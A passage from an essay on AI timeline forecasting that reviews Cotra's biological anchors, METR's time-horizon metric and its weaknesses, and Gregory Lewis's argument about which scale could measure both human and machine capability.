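The report's median date is still 24 years away, but later data already show which inputs were wrong. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) draws on a comparison by John Crox, who used figures from Epoch AI. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year. The number of operations alone grew that fast, and efficiency also tripled each year, so effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year. Over six years, the difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

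Cotra's estimates of spending and prices were fairly close. About three-quarters of the gap, measured in logarithms, came from algorithmic progress, which she had put at about 30% a year. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers couldn't yet test their methods on one. She also said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. The blogger nostalgebraist warned that her estimate of algorithmic progress rested on little evidence, although his main criticism was of the model's reliance on Moore's law.

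Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, and the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current expectations, but those are forecasts too, so the agreement doesn't confirm the model. The threefold gain in efficiency is also uncertain.

#### Cotra's own revisions

In 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040 and raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She changed her estimates partly because she had underestimated the computation a dollar could buy in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. But she put more emphasis on a lower bar for transformative AI, an argument that did not use her estimate of the brain's speed. She now thought that AI able to automate most AI research would soon lead to AI that could automate other science, and that a model could learn to do AI research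 mainly from short tasks.

She later gave a 50% chance that a milestone weaker than transformative AI would arrive by 2031 or 2032. The 2020 report had given transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, according to Alexander's earlier account, *Biological Anchors* (2022).

AI in late 2026 fits these later views better than the original forecast. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and METR attributes most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress to AI's help with research. Unless progress slows sharply, a median of 2050 now looks much too late, and 2040 probably does too. The 2020 forecast hasn't been disproved, since nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has happened yet.

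The report was right that developers could keep improving deep learning by using more computation, which many people doubted in 2020. Its long horizons now look less necessary, because today's models learned largely by predicting one token at a time, with reinforcement learning added later, and can already do tasks that take people hours or days. This makes the short-horizon anchor more plausible than its 15% weight suggested. In the last column of the table, developers reach that anchor in autumn 2027, though a tenfold error in the anchor would move the date by almost a year.

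### Forecasts based on tasks

Newer forecasts mostly use evidence about what AI can do instead of estimates based on the brain. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, built its original model around METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete. The forecast still depends on computation, but the model uses time horizons to estimate how much effective computation developers need for an AI that would be more valuable to a leading company than its human programmers.

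The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 relied mainly on an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company. All the update's authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

Cotra couldn't have used this kind of evidence in 2020, because GPT-3 could do very little research or programming by itself. The brain was the only known system that could do the whole job, so she used it to estimate the distance to human-level AI. Forecasters can now measure part of that distance directly, and the biological figures add little to predictions about the next few years. They may still serve as a rough outer limit if progress on tasks stalls.

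The newer forecasts also depend on a guessed threshold. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project guessed that AI would need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own improvement. That range is only about tenfold, while Cotra's anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude.

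## Is there a unit that measures both human and machine thinking?

Hours of human work look like a better common unit than operations, because researchers can time people and test models on the same tasks. To measure how fast AI is improving, equal steps on the scale must represent equal improvements, so a unit that only ranks models isn't enough. A claim such as "twice as capable" also requires a zero point that represents no capability.

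### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Temperature can be measured on all three kinds of scale. "Cold, warm, hot" is an ordinal scale, which gives only an order. Celsius is an interval scale, because going from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same increase as going from 20 °C to 30 °C. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because 0 °C is only the freezing point of water. Kelvin is a ratio scale, because it starts at absolute zero. In kelvins, 10 °C is 283 K and 20 °C is 293 K, which is only 3.5% higher.

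| Scale | Temperature | Claim about AI that it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Cold, warm, hot | This model is better than that one |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Models improved twice as much this year as last year |
| Ratio | Kelvins | This model is twice as capable as that one |

A score can look like a ratio scale but be only an ordinal measure of capability. Suppose the best models of four successive years score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on some test. Progress seems to be speeding up. The base-2 logarithms of the scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so progress now looks steady. Taking logarithms again gives 0, 1, 1.6 and 2, which looks like a slowdown. All three versions rank the models identically, so we can't tell from the ranking which one is right.

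Companies already rely on claims of this kind. According to Cotra, one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy applies when AI capabilities advance at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much to research. "Twice" the pace has no definite meaning on an ordinal scale, which ranks capabilities without measuring the distances between them.

### Timing people on tasks

The best-developed common unit is METR's time horizon, the time people need to do the tasks that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The easiest tasks, such as answering a question about a programming language, take people a few seconds, and the hardest take many hours.

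METR first pays professionals to do the tasks. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one slow person has less influence. Times of 30 and 120 minutes, for example, give 60 minutes instead of 75. Each model then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

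ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

- *p* is the model's chance of completing a task.
- *t* is the time people need for the task, in minutes.
- α is higher for models that succeed more often.
- β describes how quickly success falls each time *t* doubles.

When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). A model with α = 4 and β = 0.5 has a horizon of 2⁸, or 256 minutes.

| Time people need | Model's chance of success |
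|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 88% |
| 64 minutes | 73% |
| 256 minutes | 50% |
| 1,024 minutes | 27% |

The same model's 80% horizon is only 37 minutes. Anyone who needs reliable work will care more about the shorter figure.

The horizon describes how difficult tasks are, not how long a model works on them. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and a model's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

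A task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. They noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. When METR (2026) expanded the test in January, the doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but among models released in 2024 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every four months, which is eightfold growth a year.

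The pace has held since. METR updated its chart in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra's is about a working week. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a lower forecast from early 2026, of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

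METR has struggled to find tasks hard enough for newer models. The January test had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the expanded test "nearly saturated". When METR added Claude Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

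A single time horizon doesn't show how model performance differs between kinds of task. METR's November update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, and models did worse on the judgement tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

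#### The slope is firmer than the individual figures

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa, writing for METR (2026), said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The uncertainty was partly due to a shortage of tasks. In the 2025 post *how to game the metr plot*, shash42 pointed out that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that leading models had then reached.

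The human times are uncertain too. In a March analysis, METR (2026) suggested that correcting them could cut the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the whole line on a logarithmic chart moves up and its slope stays the same. The slope would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that.

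### Problems with human time as a unit

The time a task takes depends on the person doing it. METR found that its own engineers, who knew its code, were about ten times faster than contractors new to it at tasks taken from maintaining that code. The same task can therefore count as one hour or ten, and a model's time horizon changes with the choice of person.

Human time is also an awkward measure of human ability. The contractors often failed at long tasks, and their own 50% horizon, calculated by the same method, is only about an hour and a half. A 15-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model is ten times as good as a professional programmer.

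*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its success rate equals the human success rate, instead of a fixed 50%. This definition gives Claude Opus 4.5 an absurd horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, because the human and model success curves have such similar slopes that they don't meet until then.

The same amount of human time also corresponds to different levels of difficulty in different kinds of work. A follow-up study by METR found that models' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Horizons can differ widely even within research and programming. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data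 on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure. Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation, but real work is also messier than METR's tasks and harder to mark automatically.

#### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the formula's straight line with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, to estimate from the data how difficulty rises with human time.

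The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks that take people 20 minutes were barely harder for AI than 3-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible version also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's formula did.

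This doesn't undo the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score based on its chance of success across all the tasks. These scores correlate almost perfectly with the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore show ability on its tasks well, even where the conversion into minutes is poor. But tasks lasting weeks may not follow the same line, and a new flat or steep stretch could easily go unnoticed.

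### Lewis's argument

Gregory Lewis, a contractor for Forethought, made a more general objection in August 2026. He argues that every measure of AI capability stretches the true scale in an unknown way. A better model usually gets a higher score, but equal gaps in score may not reflect equal gaps in capability. The ECI, Epoch AI's combined capability score, has this problem because the S-shaped curve in its formula determines what counts as an equal step.

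Lewis argues that time horizons don't clearly escape the problem. Minutes have a true zero and real ratios, but they measure time, and how time relates to ability is still unknown. He gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later and has a horizon of 719. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that increase of 426 minutes would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

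The table compares that step with earlier ones, using METR's estimates of 2 seconds for GPT-2, 9 seconds for GPT-3 and 4 minutes for GPT-4.

| Step | Minutes added | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | 289 | 6.2 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 426 | 1.3 |

If we count in doublings, the last step is only a tenth of the progress from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, which is much easier to believe. Both horizons are very uncertain, but the same discrepancy appears anywhere on an exponential curve that doubles from one model to the next.

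Lewis thinks doublings work better because of how people work, and that the exponential may reveal little about AI. He proposes that human time rises exponentially with difficulty:

time ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability)

Each extra unit of difficulty makes a task take ten times as long, and each extra unit of ability makes it take a tenth as long. An adult who knows the multiplication table answers far faster than a child who has to calculate, but might need weeks for a problem that a doctoral student in mathematics finds routine. Few people would say that their abilities differ by factors of thousands. Studies of human response times support this scale, since the times tend to vary by multiples and differences in ability multiply them.

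If this is right, a model that improves by the same amount each year will have an exponentially growing horizon. METR's raw results fit this, since Lewis finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points of tasks completed. The time-horizon chart, which rises exponentially, and the ECI chart, which rises in straight lines, would then be much the same chart with different vertical axes.

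Taking logarithms doesn't settle the matter, as Lewis recognises. Equal steps in one sense of "capable" need not be equal in another. For example, employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be twice as useful.

#### METR's position

Alexander Barry of METR and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI commented on drafts of Lewis's essay, though they don't necessarily agree with it. METR had already conceded part of Lewis's case. In his January note, Kwa wrote that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, and that the exact horizon of any one model matters little. He stood by the long-run slope and its implication that the horizon would reach one month of work (167 hours) in 2030. At the newer pace of 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would grow from GPT-6 Astra's one working week to one month of work in about seven months,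 by spring 2027.

Kwa also gives a reason to doubt that doublings are equal steps. An AI that could do anything a person can would arguably have an infinite horizon, since no task would be too long for it. To get there, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially, which means later doublings come more easily than earlier ones. How much easier they get is almost unknown, but in the AI Futures Project's model, changing this one number can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

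### Did test design cause the 2024 speed-up?

The ECI and the time horizon both started rising faster in 2024, and forecasters often treat each as confirmation of the other. Lewis suggests that the tests may have caused some of the speedup in both.

Researchers released many new benchmarks from 2024 on, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where reasoning models do best. The new benchmarks also separate models more sharply, with slopes in Epoch AI's formula about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older ones. An index that relies increasingly on such tests could favour the strengths of the newest models and make their progress look faster.

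METR's test has a similar division between two kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter of its tasks are single short actions, and most of the rest need many steps. The trend changes slope at about the point where leading models moved from the first group to the second. Small improvements have a larger effect on long tasks, just as they do on long answers with all-or-nothing scoring. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 97%, its chance of completing 20 steps without an error rises from 36% to 54%.

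The seam would also explain why Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by about a quarter, instead of rising, when Lewis changed the data so that the model passed every short task it had failed. METR fits one slope to short and long tasks together, so perfect scores on the short ones make the fitted curve steeper, and it drops below 50% sooner.

Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, and the records of individual companies suggest that test design doesn't fully explain the acceleration in 2024. If a discontinuity in the tests had caused it, each company's progress should have sped up at the same score, but Anthropic's stayed steady through the range where OpenAI's had sped up. The tests may have exaggerated the change, but it probably wasn't all an illusion. Either way, the two measures confirm each other less strongly than they seem to.

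### Other possible units

#### Predicting the next word

Bits per letter can measure how well both people and language models predict text. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess English text one letter at a time. From the number of guesses they needed, he estimated that each letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information. Researchers can also express a language model's pretraining loss in bits per letter.

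In 2022, Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues directly compared how well people and language models predict the next token in a text. In one experiment, people tried to name the token. In another, they judged which of two tokens was more likely to come next, which let the researchers estimate a human perplexity. In both, people did worse than even the smallest commercial version of GPT-3, which could do very little useful work.

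Prediction therefore puts people and machines on one scale, but few would accept the resulting order as a ranking of thinking. Models spend their whole pretraining on this task, which people hardly ever do. Lewis compares prediction with reaction time. Psychologists can measure reaction time in exact ratios, and it is weakly related to intelligence, but someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent.

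#### Winning odds

People and computers already share a unit in chess. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, converts a difference in rating into odds of winning, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Lewis notes that the underlying odds form a true ratio scale, since a player who doubles in strength has double the odds against every opponent.

Comparing players by their odds of winning works for chess because being good at chess mostly means beating other players, but most work has no opponent. If one model beats another 999 times out of 1,000 on programming problems, the odds are about 1,000 to 1, but its programs may be only slightly better each time. Odds also lose meaning at the extremes, because the best chess programs never lose to people and would therefore count as infinitely better.

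#### Cost for equal work

METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", which compares what people and AI agents achieve with the same money. Agents tend to make quick progress on a problem and then stall, while people progress more slowly but keep improving. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which both have achieved the same improvement, so agents are better value only on smaller budgets.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500. Six agents started from a record of about 86 seconds and spent more than $10,000 in all. Their horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000, the point at which the best agent had matched the 1.2% improvement that the same money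 would buy from people. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, while those from the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 held up.

Measuring in dollars allows ratios. Unlike the time horizon, it also includes the cost of experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the total in most runs, and it gives credit for small improvements instead of only a pass or a fail. But the method needs a problem with a numerical goal and fairly steady returns to effort. It also depends on wages and chip prices, so a model's horizon could change even if the model didn't. And if agents no longer stall before people do, the two curves never cross and the horizon no longer exists, just when the comparison would matter most.

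#### Economic value

Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option because they are closest to what people care about. A company can compare a programmer's salary with the price of an AI subscription, and how much more a buyer will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them.

However, a task's price doesn't always reflect its difficulty. Kwa reports that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Prices also fall as an ability becomes common, even when the ability itself hasn't declined. A cheap calculator now does arithmetic that companies once paid rooms of clerks to do.

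Value also depends on how people use a model. In 2025 and 2026, the time horizon rose from about one hour to about five. Over the same period, METR first found that AI slowed programmers by about 20%, then found, with many caveats, that it sped them up by about as much. Some of the gain may have been easier work rather than more output. Revenue and wages would not measure that, and they also depend on competition, regulation and how quickly companies reorganise.

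#### Training computation

Training computation meets the formal requirements for a unit. Zero FLOP means no training, and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is twice as much computation as 10²⁶ FLOP for any model in any year. None of the measures of capability has both properties.

The count of operations is exact, but it measures how much computation the developer used, not what the model learned. A run that produces nothing usable can take as many operations as one that produces the best model in the world. The unit works even less well for people, because plausible estimates of the computation needed to match a brain differ by a factor of 10,000.
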